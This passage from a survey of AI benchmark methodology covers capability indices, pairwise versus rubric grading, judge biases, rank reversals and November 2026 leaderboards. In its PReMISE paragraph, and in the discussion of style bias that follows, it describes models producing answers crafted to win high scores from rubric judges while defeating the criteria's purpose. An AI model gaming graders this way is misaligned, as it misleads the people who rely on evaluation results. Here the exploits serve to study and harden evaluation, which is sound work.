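where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. With every slope set to 1, this has the one-parameter form. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rose from 140 to 150 on the index would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore tells models near 145 apart much better, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

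Nobody sets the weights by hand here, but Epoch AI still chooses the benchmarks, 41 of them according to its *Overview*. It leaves out leaderboards with Elo-style ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. As with Arena, the data don't determine the scale, so Epoch AI assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because it fits all the results together, new data about other models can shift a model's value slightly. A model could therefore cross a legal threshold of, say, 160 without anyone retesting it.

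Like a pairwise rating, the index assumes that one number can describe each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that this isn't really true and makes the assumption for simplicity. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work and employed two of the five authors. The paper fits 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The predictions were good on most benchmarks with enough data, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A general index could mislead a regulator concerned with one ability, such as hacking, and Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber skills.

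### Averages and pairwise ratings from the same answers

In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) computed both kinds of ranking from the same answers, which isolates the effect of the arithmetic. The answers came from nine programs that detect toxic comments (63,812 examples), eight that sort reviews into five levels of sentiment (2,210 examples) and six that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone (488 examples). For the pairwise ratings, the researchers compared answers two at a time without human voters, gave the win to the one closer to the correct answer, and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the results.

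On the toxic comments, the pairwise ranking bore little relation to the ranking by accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.23). XGBoost was the least accurate program, at 75.4%, but came first in the pairwise ranking. Its answers were always 0 or 1, while other programs gave probabilities in between. If a comment is toxic and a rival gives it 0.97, XGBoost's answer of 1 is closer to the truth and wins, although both programs are right. When XGBoost is wrong, its error is as large as possible, but the pairwise rating counts a large loss the same as a narrow one. After Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every answer to 0 or 1, 88% of comparisons were ties and the correlation rose to 0.93.

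The experiment treated the majority vote of the same nine programs as the correct answer, so its accuracy figures measured agreement with the majority. This makes the figures doubtful, but the reward for extreme answers would exist even with a proper answer key.

On the rewriting task, Levtsov and Ustalov copied the systems' outputs and attached long random strings to 5% of the copied outputs. The damaged copy of the best system, Crowd, then had a worse (higher) average edit distance than the undamaged runner-up, 273 to 230. Edit distance counts the changes that separate an output from the reference text. In the pairwise rating, the damaged copy stayed well ahead, by 0.189 to 0.093, because a ruined answer loses one comparison however bad it is.

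Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that average scores rank systems more reliably when the correct answer is easy to define. They consider pairwise comparisons better at finding strong systems with low average scores, especially in writing tasks, where quality is hard to define. Their datasets are old and the newest language model included was Llama 2, so the results are only suggestive for frontier models.

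Their case for pairwise ratings also depends on which average the ratings are compared with. The damaged copy of Crowd kept second place on chrF, an average score based on overlapping characters, so the fault lay mainly in the other average, which a few bad answers could lower so much. On a right-or-wrong benchmark, no failure can lower the total by more than one point, so pairwise ratings lose this advantage.

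Someone choosing a writing assistant may well want the system that is usually best, even if one answer in twenty is ruined. A safety regulator may care mostly about that one answer, but neither a win rate nor a pass rate measures how bad it was.

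## Rubric grading and how it reorders answers compared head to head

A rubric can separate a slightly flawed answer from a dangerous one because its writers decide how many points to add for each strength and deduct for each mistake.

### From criteria to a score

The physicians who wrote HealthBench gave every criterion a weight between −10 and +10. Positive weights are for things an answer should do, and negative weights are for faults. The judge only decides whether each criterion applies. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official scoring procedure, in which the score for one conversation is

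$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where w is a criterion's weight and z is 1 if the criterion applies and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with every strength and no faults scores 1, or 100%.

One HealthBench user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone and wants to improve their posture. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three of the criteria for this question, which in paraphrase are:

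- +9 for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture
- +6 for suggesting less texting and more phone calls
- −5 for failing to recommend professional help if symptoms such as weakness or numbness develop or get worse

Suppose these were the whole rubric. An answer that gives only posture advice earns 9 points and loses 5 for omitting the medical warning, so it scores 4/15, or 27%. Adding the warning raises the score to 9/15, or 60%. Adding the tip about phone calls instead raises it to (9 + 6 − 5)/15, or 67%. The rubric therefore ranks the answer with the phone tip above the one with the warning, though a doctor comparing the two side by side might well choose the one with the warning.

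Some answers score below zero. HealthBench's official procedure averages the scores from all conversations and raises the average to zero if it is negative. But *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a version that raises each negative score to zero before averaging, which can reverse the ranking of two models. If Model A scores 70% and −30% on two conversations and Model B scores 30% on both, B leads by 30% to 20% under the official rule, but A leads by 35% to 30% under the other.

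A third version, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives points for avoiding each fault and adds those points to the denominator. The posture-only answer would then score 9/20, or 45%, instead of 27%. Regulators who set a pass mark of 40% would need to specify which version to use.

### Answer length and the newer benchmark

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks of the kind clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues explain in *HealthBench Professional* (2026) that at least three physicians wrote and reviewed its rubrics. The benchmark deliberately over-represents tasks that were difficult for recent OpenAI models. That probably puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because some of those tasks might be easy for a rival. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes using physicians'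 feedback both to write rubrics and to improve ChatGPT, so its models' answers may meet the rubrics' criteria unusually well.

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric. *MDIA* (2026), which tested a medical system on the benchmark, reports an average score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts the score for length:

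$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length in characters, so each 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 lowers the score by about three percentage points. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores of 59.08 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.76 for Claude Opus 5, both without extended reasoning. The gap equals the penalty for about 450 characters, so a different penalty might have put Claude first.

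This penalty is fixed in advance, so developers can adjust the length of their answers to it, whereas Arena's style control estimates the effect of length from the votes. The MDIA team instructed its system to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789.

### Criteria that offset each other and criteria that cap the grade

HealthBench adds and subtracts points, so enough small strengths can make up for a serious mistake. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, gives a severe example. An AI grader marked three model-written judgments for a Polish public-procurement exam, using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

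One remedy is a larger penalty. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and only 1 for poor formatting. But points earned on other criteria can still offset a large penalty, and WHBench has 23 criteria.

A cap, by contrast, limits the grade regardless of the other points. In the loan example, giving zero to any answer with a wrong total would turn Model B's 4–1 win into a 1–0 defeat. *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses a related rule, giving a medical answer no credit unless it meets enough of its 30 criteria, but an answer could pass that threshold and still contain a dangerous mistake. Another option is to record critical failures separately from the grade, as *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) does.

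Caps probably suit safety rules better than sums do, but they give a single decision by the judge far more influence. If the judge wrongly finds a dangerous error, the answer loses all its points.

### Rubrics as measurement specifications

Changing a rubric changes the measurement even if the judge stays the same, so *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the rubric and the judge together as one measuring instrument. In its example, a shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. A judge looking for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply might give a high score to a fluent one that invents a 60-day limit.

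To find such weaknesses, the researchers had one AI model write answers that would score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge then scored the answers, and another model, which didn't see the scores, checked whether the high-scoring ones were really exploits. The attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time. Rewriting the criteria, for example with maximum scores and rules against offsetting, reduced this to 36.0%. Agreement between judges would have been a poor guide to this improvement, because judges can all misread a criterion in the same way. It hardly changed, going from 0.531 to 0.519, where 1 is perfect.

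A judge model's verdict may also depend less on a criterion than the criterion's author expects. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of the criteria without changing the answers. The judge should have reversed every verdict, but did so for only 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some may still have been faulty, but that seems unlikely to explain most of such a large shortfall.

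A rubric's wording matters most when a case is close to the line between two grades. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models classify 253 answers from Japanese companies to investors on a five-step scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. Asked about dividends, one company said it would "consider it positively". Read literally, that is a weak commitment, but in Japanese business language it can be a polite way of promising nothing. Two of the study's five rubrics produced the same label in only 70.0% to 83.4% of cases. With instructions that favoured the practical reading, 27.5% of the official weak commitments became neutral. The rubrics also differed in length and examples, so the wording of the definitions may not have caused the whole shift.

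*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts on six features, including their length and how they presented the criteria, and found that no feature consistently made judges agree more. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends retesting a prompt's reliability whenever its rubric items are reordered. By that standard, a regulation that refers to a rubric grade should specify the exact text of the rubric as well as the judge.

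The criteria can also be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional against clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of them and contradicted 28. Another 150 weren't clinical, and the guidelines neither supported nor contradicted most of the rest. An AI model did most of this checking, and the researchers put its error rate at 3% at most.

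### HypoArena: the same criteria used both ways

HypoArena, the benchmark introduced in *Before the Action*, keeps the questions, the judge and the criteria the same and changes how the judge uses the criteria. Most comparisons of leaderboards change all three at once. HypoArena has 988 unsolved cases from six fields: biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, IT failures and accident investigation. The researchers built each case from a published document, such as an accident report, by removing its conclusions. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses worth investigating, with supporting evidence or a plan for testing them.

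The judge model, Seed 2.0 Pro, used six criteria. Three applied to each hypothesis: its basis in the facts, its insight, and the quality of its support. The other three applied to the whole set: its breadth, how distinct its hypotheses were, and its usefulness to an investigator. For the pairwise ratings, the judge compared two answers with these criteria in mind, once in each order, and chose one of five verdicts from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". For the rubric grades, it saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 5 on each criterion that applied.

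This comparison produced the taus of 0.52 to 0.82 mentioned earlier, one for each field. In the overall rankings, 28 of 31 entries changed rank. Each model appears twice, once answering directly and once using structured analysis techniques, and the remaining entry is a reference answer derived from the original document. The top three entries in the pairwise ranking each fell three places, and the reference answer rose from eighth to first.

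The figure of 28 overstates the disagreement, because one entry that jumps from eighth to first pushes seven others down a place. In the published rankings, 70 of 465 pairs (15%) are reversed, which gives a tau of 0.70. Some of these reversals may be ties. For example, the leading Claude Sonnet 4.6 entry fell behind two GPT-5.4 entries, but all three had an average grade of 4.73.

Other reversals are harder to dismiss. When answering directly, DeepSeek V4 Pro won 48% of its head-to-head comparisons and GPT-5.4 mini won 27%, yet GPT-5.4 mini had the higher average rubric grade, 4.46 to 4.36.

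The researchers also asked experts in biomedicine, finance and social science to make 1,500 pairwise comparisons. The experts' ranking of the models agreed closely with the AI judge's overall, with a tau of 0.90. Tau was 0.97 in finance, 0.85 in social science and 0.53 in biomedicine, where the top three models were still the same. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each pair of models would have only about four in each field, so chance could explain some of the disagreement.

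This check supports using the AI judge in place of experts for comparisons, at least in finance and social science. It doesn't show that comparison is the better protocol, because the experts never graded answers on the 1–5 scale. If they had, their grades might have reordered the models too. The check also didn't cover the other three fields, though a second AI judge produced the same overall top three. In biomedicine, replacing experts with an AI judge changed the order about as much as changing protocols did in the field where the protocols disagreed most.

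### Compressed grades

The remedy depends on why the two protocols rank answers differently. A finer scale would help if grades were too bunched together, and a better judge would help if superficial features were misleading the current one. Neither would remove a difference in what the protocols measure.

HypoArena's grades were bunched together, with 95–98% of those in the three scientific fields at 4 or higher. The paper reports that grading compressed the differences between models by a factor of 430 to 725, but this figure means little because it comes from dividing rating points by grade points, which are different units.

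A ceiling on rubric scores can reverse the ranking of two models as well as narrow the gap between them. Suppose that on a scale with no upper limit, Model A scores 6 on nine answers and 2 on the tenth, while Model B scores 5 on all ten. Model A wins nine of the ten head-to-head comparisons and has the higher average, 5.6 to 5. If the scale stops at 5, A's nine 6s become 5s, its average drops to 4.7, and B ranks first.

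*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that GPT-5, grading on a scale from 0 to 100, used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always chose a winner, and its choices recovered information missing from the scores. Human graders can have the same problem. In one study covered by *SoK*, attorneys' comparisons of legal answers recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. But on American law exams, comparing answers head to head with a rubric did no better than ordinary rubric grading.

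A forced choice can also create an apparent difference between answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models gave pairs of answers nearly equal scores but still chose winners when comparing them, and often chose differently when asked again. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference between single scoring and pairwise comparison in how well they matched reference labels. Many judges gave every reply the same score, which made single scoring useless for them. But Qwen 2.5 72B varied its scores, and on one criterion, coherence, they matched the labels better than its comparisons did (0.353 to 0.245, where 1 is perfect agreement).

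Compression is real, but it depends heavily on the judge and doesn't fit the pattern of reversals in HypoArena very well. For the direct answers, the published averages show reversals in about 14% of pairs in the scientific fields and 17% in the other three, where grades were lower and had more room to vary. If the ceiling were the main cause, the scientific fields should have had more reversals.

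### Bias towards superficial features

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style misleads judges more when they compare two answers head to head or when they score each one separately. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewrote the one a judge had liked less, making it more assertive, more complicated or more flattering without changing its facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two head to head, and in 9% when it scored each separately from 1 to 7.

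Compression could explain part of that gap, since a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will rarely change its scores. The researchers' second experiment makes it less likely that compression explains all of it. They wrote answers that followed three formatting instructions and others that broke one, two or all of them, so that a program could check which was better. When the worse answers were made more assertive, the judges' comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two instructions, but their scores for single answers stayed about as accurate.

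When two answers were equally good, judges who scored each answer separately gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time. The same judges declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons, even though the instructions allowed ties. Rewriting the three lowest-ranked models' answers in a more assertive style moved those models considerably up the pairwise ranking and had a smaller effect on the ranking by scores.

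These results are good evidence that comparison can magnify differences in style. But the judges were open models from 2024, and Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models partly because those models strongly favoured answers in a particular position. HypoArena's newer judge was given every pair in both orders, which reduces position bias but not a preference for confident prose.

Detailed rubrics may offer some protection against length bias and self-preference. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers gained no advantage, and judges from two developers didn't favour their own developer's answers. The study included only one model from each developer, so it can't rule out self-preference in general. Longer answers can still score higher when the extra text meets more of the rubric's criteria, as on HealthBench Professional.

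### Different things to measure

Even a perfect judge could order HypoArena's models differently under the two protocols, because they weight the same criteria differently. For cases with several hypotheses, the rubric grade gives equal weight to the average quality of the individual hypotheses and the quality of the set as a whole. A weak fourth hypothesis lowers that average. In a head-to-head comparison, the judge can weigh all six criteria however it likes, and might prefer the longer list because it contains one excellent idea. This can't happen in the scientific cases, which call for only one hypothesis, and that is consistent with their lower rate of reversals. But the difference is small, and the researchers say that the changes in rank don't identify a cause.

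A judge's standards may also shift from one pair to the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 AI judges on 650 questions, with six answers to each. When the answers came from models of very different ability, a judge's scores for individual answers agreed with its head-to-head comparisons on 46–78% of pairs. When all six came from the same model, no judge exceeded 42%. When the judge wrote one rubric for each question and reused it for every pair, verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%, and logical contradictions, such as circular preferences, fell by 11.0%. This suggests the judges had been applying somewhat different standards to different pairs.

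When two people saw the same pair of answers in opposite orders, their verdicts also conflicted, 14.5% of the time on the easier set and 33.2% on the harder one. Some disagreement between protocols would therefore remain even if people did the judging.

Medicine offers the strongest evidence that the protocols can measure different qualities. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) collected more than 376,000 rubric ratings and 26,804 blind comparisons of 13 models from at least 736 clinicians, and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. Clinicians made both kinds of judgment, so an AI judge's quirks can't explain the difference between preferences and safety ratings. Answer length may still have influenced their choices, but a clinician can also reasonably prefer the more useful of two answers and give it a low safety rating.

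## Telling a real rank reversal from a tie

When two rankings put a pair of models in opposite orders, the models may be too close in performance to separate, as some of HypoArena's reversed pairs probably were. A regulator who mistakes such a tie for a disagreement between protocols might replace a sound protocol and gain nothing.

### What counts as a reversal

Let Δ_P be the gap between Models A and B that protocol P would show with unlimited tasks or votes, and Δ_Q the gap under protocol Q. There is a rank reversal if

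$$\Delta_P > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_Q < 0,$$

or the other way round. Nobody can observe these gaps directly, so the evidence has to be two confidence intervals, one entirely above zero and the other entirely below it. A reversal is therefore only as certain as the less certain of its two gaps.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied this test to small language models answering 2,365 multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt, and Qwen led by 16.6 points with two. The intervals for both gaps excluded zero, even after Li and Ni widened them to cover every pair on the benchmark at once. Averaging the two settings would have put Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hidden the reversal.

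Four other things can look like a reversal, and the most common is sampling error. Suppose two models attempt the same 500 tasks. Model A solves 22 that Model B fails, and B solves 20 that A fails, so A leads by two tasks, or 0.4 points. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the gap. If b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one model solves, and n is the total, the standard error of the gap is

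$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to 2.9 points, so another 500 tasks of the same kind could easily put B ahead.

Large benchmarks can also fail to separate closely ranked models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) required a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which a benchmark of the same size would detect 80% of the time. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro had smaller gaps, even though the benchmark has 12,032 questions. Kotawala warns that failing this test doesn't show that two models are equal.

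A gap between two models' scores can also be real but too small to matter. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on 5,700 MMLU questions, each with 100 versions of the prompt. That much data was enough to tell all 15 models apart. When only gaps above two points counted, the possible ranks of many models overlapped.

The rankings may also use different mixes of tasks. This can cause a real change in order, just as changing the weights in a composite index can. But it doesn't mean that two methods, such as voting and scoring, disagree, because the new tasks could have reordered the models under either method.

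The same applies when rankings use different sources to decide which answers are correct. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-browsing test that asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The test's rule accepted only the park's name and failed the reply, which an expert would pass. An expert and the rule could therefore rank two agents differently from the same answers.

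### A procedure for comparing two agents

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, combines these checks into one procedure. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied deleted Arena votes.) The user first states which mix of tasks the comparison is about, and the procedure then gives the pair the first of these labels that applies:

1. **Unsupported:** one of the agents has no results on some of the tasks in that mix.
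2. **Verifier-sensitive:** experts or official tests choose one winner, and a cheaper automatic check chooses the other.
3. **Underpowered:** the interval for the gap includes zero, or the gap is smaller than two points.
4. **Target-sensitive:** the stated mix produces a clear winner opposite to the published order, or moves the gap by clearly more than two points.
5. **Stable:** none of the other labels applies.

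Near the top of SWE-bench Verified, for example, Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.792 and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code scored 0.788, a difference of two tasks out of 500. The tasks come from 12 software projects of very unequal size, and Huang asked how the entries would compare if every project counted equally.

Both entries have results for all 12 projects, so the comparison is supported. There is no second set of verdicts to check against the official tests. With equal weights, Live-SWE-agent's score falls to 0.768 and TRAE's to 0.780, so the order flips. But the new gap is only 1.2 points, under the margin, so the procedure stops at "underpowered". The data can't separate the two entries, so they don't establish that the task mix caused a reversal.

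Checking precision before checking the task mix prevents false alarms. In Huang's simulations, a simpler rule that ignored uncertainty wrongly labelled the task mix as the cause in 47 of 300 cases where one agent was ahead on every kind of task. The full rule labelled 99.7% of those cases correctly.

Huang then compared all 45 pairs in the SWE-bench top ten. Five were stable, one was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. Equal weighting moved 31 of the 45 gaps by at least two points, so the task mix may matter a good deal, but there was rarely enough data to confirm it.

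Even the five stable results depend on testing each pair separately. If all ten entries were equally good, 45 such tests at the 95% level would still produce about two false winners on average. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for this, no pair had a clear winner.

Weighting projects equally partly explains why so few pairs were resolved. A project with few tasks then counts as much as one with many, so a handful of results can move the whole score. The interval for Live-SWE-agent's reweighted score runs from 0.690 to 0.833, about twice as wide as the interval for a plain average over 500 tasks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, weighted the tasks of SWE-bench Verified equally and still found that 13 of 173 entries belonged in the leading group. They estimated that luck had raised the leaders' score of 79.2%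 by 0.9 points, more than the 0.8 points by which a new entry typically set a record in 2025.

### When experts and automatic checks choose different winners

AgentRewardBench has expert verdicts on 1,302 attempts by four agents at web tasks, which researchers can use to check automatic verdicts. In Huang's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by the experts' verdicts, but GPT-4o ranks first by those of an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini.

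This may be another near-tie. One agent, Llama 3.3, couldn't process images and had no results on the visual tasks, so Huang also compared all four agents on the remaining groups of tasks, weighting each group equally. The success rates, as judged by the experts, were then 30.0% for Claude and 27.6% for GPT-4o, with heavily overlapping intervals.

There is better evidence that the automatic verdicts were wrong, and wrong by different amounts for different agents. The benchmarks' own rules missed 42% of the successes that experts recognised, and GPT-4o-mini passed 18% of the failures. On one set of tasks, WebArena, Lù and colleagues report these success rates:

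| Agent | Experts | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 78 tasks per agent. If each agent ran 78 tasks, the rules lowered GPT-4o's count by a net 13 successes and Qwen's by only three, which turned Qwen's seven-task deficit into a three-task lead. That lead is too small to establish a reversal. But anyone who trusted the rules would have badly underestimated GPT-4o, and running more tasks with the same rules wouldn't correct that.

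### Near-tied models on different questions

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tests whether the order of closely matched models depends on which questions a benchmark includes. Some questions favour one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, over another of similar general ability. In educational testing, this is called differential item functioning (DIF).

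The researchers kept the half of each benchmark's questions that least favoured particular model families, and weighted them to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. They chose the questions using models from one set of publishers and ranked models from another set, so no model's answers influenced the test used to rank it. Because shorter tests are noisier, they also built 1,000 random half-length tests with the same mix for comparison.

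The overall rankings hardly changed. Only 2.5–4.2% of pairs from different families swapped places. Among pairs that started within one point of each other, far more did:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on the selected half | Reversed on a typical random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
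| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Ordering each pair at random would reverse 50% of them, so the published order of near-tied models on MMLU-Pro barely predicts their order on the selected half. On four of the benchmarks, the choice of questions clearly had an effect beyond that of shortening the test.

The cause is less clear. On those four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also reversed more often than on random halves, by about 10 percentage points, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. The effect remained when Zheng and Yang included pairs up to five points apart, but that group contains all the near-ties, so the result doesn't show that five-point leads often reverse.

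### Variation within and between AI judges

An AI judge adds another source of error, because it can give different verdicts on the same answers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges assess ten models' answers ten times on the benchmarks Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The judges ran at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. (One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, didn't complete AlpacaEval.)

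With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on Arena-Hard, two runs differed on 4.9% of verdicts, compared with only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed on 9.7% of AlpacaEval verdicts. Most of these differences averaged out over hundreds of prompts. Gemini's verdicts put the same models in the top three and the top five in every run, although the order of some closely matched models changed. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the models in the Arena-Hard top three changed in at least half of the comparisons between runs.

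The limited number of prompts was a bigger problem. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were too close to separate. Ayyagari averaged the ten runs to remove most of the judge's inconsistency, and the number was still six. A tester would therefore need more prompts to separate these pairs, because running the judge again would do little to help.

Changing the judge affected the rankings more than rerunning the same judge. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ordered about 18% of model pairs differently on Arena-Hard (a Kendall's tau of 0.64), but only about 2% on AlpacaEval (0.96). Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, based mostly on developers' product ranges, model generations and public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight in every run of every judge.

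One failure looks like a clear reversal. The Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B in all ten runs, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher in all of theirs. Gemini may have favoured its own answers, or the judges may have treated unfinished answers differently, since a length limit had cut off roughly 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. The ten runs also used the same 500 prompts, so the judges disagreed consistently on those prompts but might not on another 500.

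### Are most reported reversals ties?

When neighbouring models at the top of a leaderboard swap places, they are probably tied. Most of Huang's pairs were unresolved, and Xu and colleagues found more than one model in the leading group on 12 of 14 benchmarks. A study that counts every swap in such a group as a reversal will greatly exaggerate how much protocols disagree.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) ranked models by how well their confidence matched their accuracy, then repeated the comparison in ways that controlled for differences in accuracy. Of 720 comparisons, 265 reversed. When the researchers resampled the questions, 122 of the 265 stayed reversed at least 95% of the time. More than half of the apparent reversals therefore failed a fairly demanding test, but the 122 that passed are too many to dismiss as chance.

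*RankShift* (2026) studied 16 models that convert documents into structured text. As a baseline for ordinary noise, it measured how often pairs of models changed order between scoring methods of the same type, which was about 16.7%. Between methods of different types, 25–36% of pairs changed order in six of nine comparisons, significantly more than the baseline. The test probably overstated the significance, because the 120 pairs share the same 16 models and aren't independent. But resampling the pages also showed that individual models changed rank systematically, so the excess is unlikely to be only noise.

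The clearest reversals are real, but they come from large changes to the tasks in a test. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), seven of 15 pairs of models changed order between languages, and all seven reversals remained significant after a correction for testing 15 pairs. GPT-4o ranked first in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini in the other five languages. For each pair of models, the researchers used the two languages with the strongest reversal, which makes the effects look larger than they would for two languages chosen in advance.

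Li and Ni found 16 reversals among 270 pairs with their strict test. Most involved one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its drop on the benchmark described above disappeared when the two worked examples were presented as earlier turns of a chat. These reversals are therefore real but quite specific to one model and one way of writing the prompt.

Strict tests also miss real reversals. If each of two protocols has an 80% chance of detecting its gap, and their errors are independent, both will detect their gaps only 64% of the time, so more than a third of real reversals of that size would look like ties. A small study that finds no reversals is therefore weak evidence that two protocols agree.

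Despite the objection, there is still evidence that changing the scoring method, the language or the prompt can reorder some models by more than chance would explain. This evidence comes mostly from small, older or specialised models, and it doesn't establish how often voting and scoring rank today's frontier models in opposite orders. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini in HypoArena are a plausible case, but someone would first have to test whether chance could explain the small gap between their rubric grades.

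## Where current leaderboards disagree about frontier models

Several leaderboards published scores for the frontier models of November 2026, and some of the gaps are large enough to test for real reversals.

### Arena and Surge AI in November 2026

On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard using 9.2 million votes. Surge AI's DAYJOB leaderboards instead test models as agents on long professional jobs. According to Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, the tax version has 50 assignments spanning 1,789 files, and its scores count the attempts that meet a 95% rubric threshold. The finance, healthcare and law versions probably use similar grading.

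The table shows eight leading models from Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse), Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT).

| Model | Arena rating | Finance | Healthcare | Law | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 23.8% | 35.2% | 13.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 50.5% | 47.2% | 26.2% | 12.8% |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 ± 6 | 38.8% | 31.2% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
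| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 42.5% | 48.3% | 23.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 43.7% | 45.0% | 26.5% | 15.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ± 5 | 36.5% | 31.2% | 22.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,485 ± 4 at most | 37.3% | 28.4% | 36.6% | 4.8% |

The 95% intervals come from a slightly earlier copy of the Arena board, from before Neon and Fable 5.2 joined it. GPT-6 Astra has been on the board since September but isn't in the top 15. In the earlier copy, OpenAI's best model ranked 23rd with 1,485 points, so GPT-6 Astra can't have scored higher than that. Two models ran at different effort settings on the two sites. Opus 5.5, for example, ran at high effort on Arena and at maximum effort for Surge AI.

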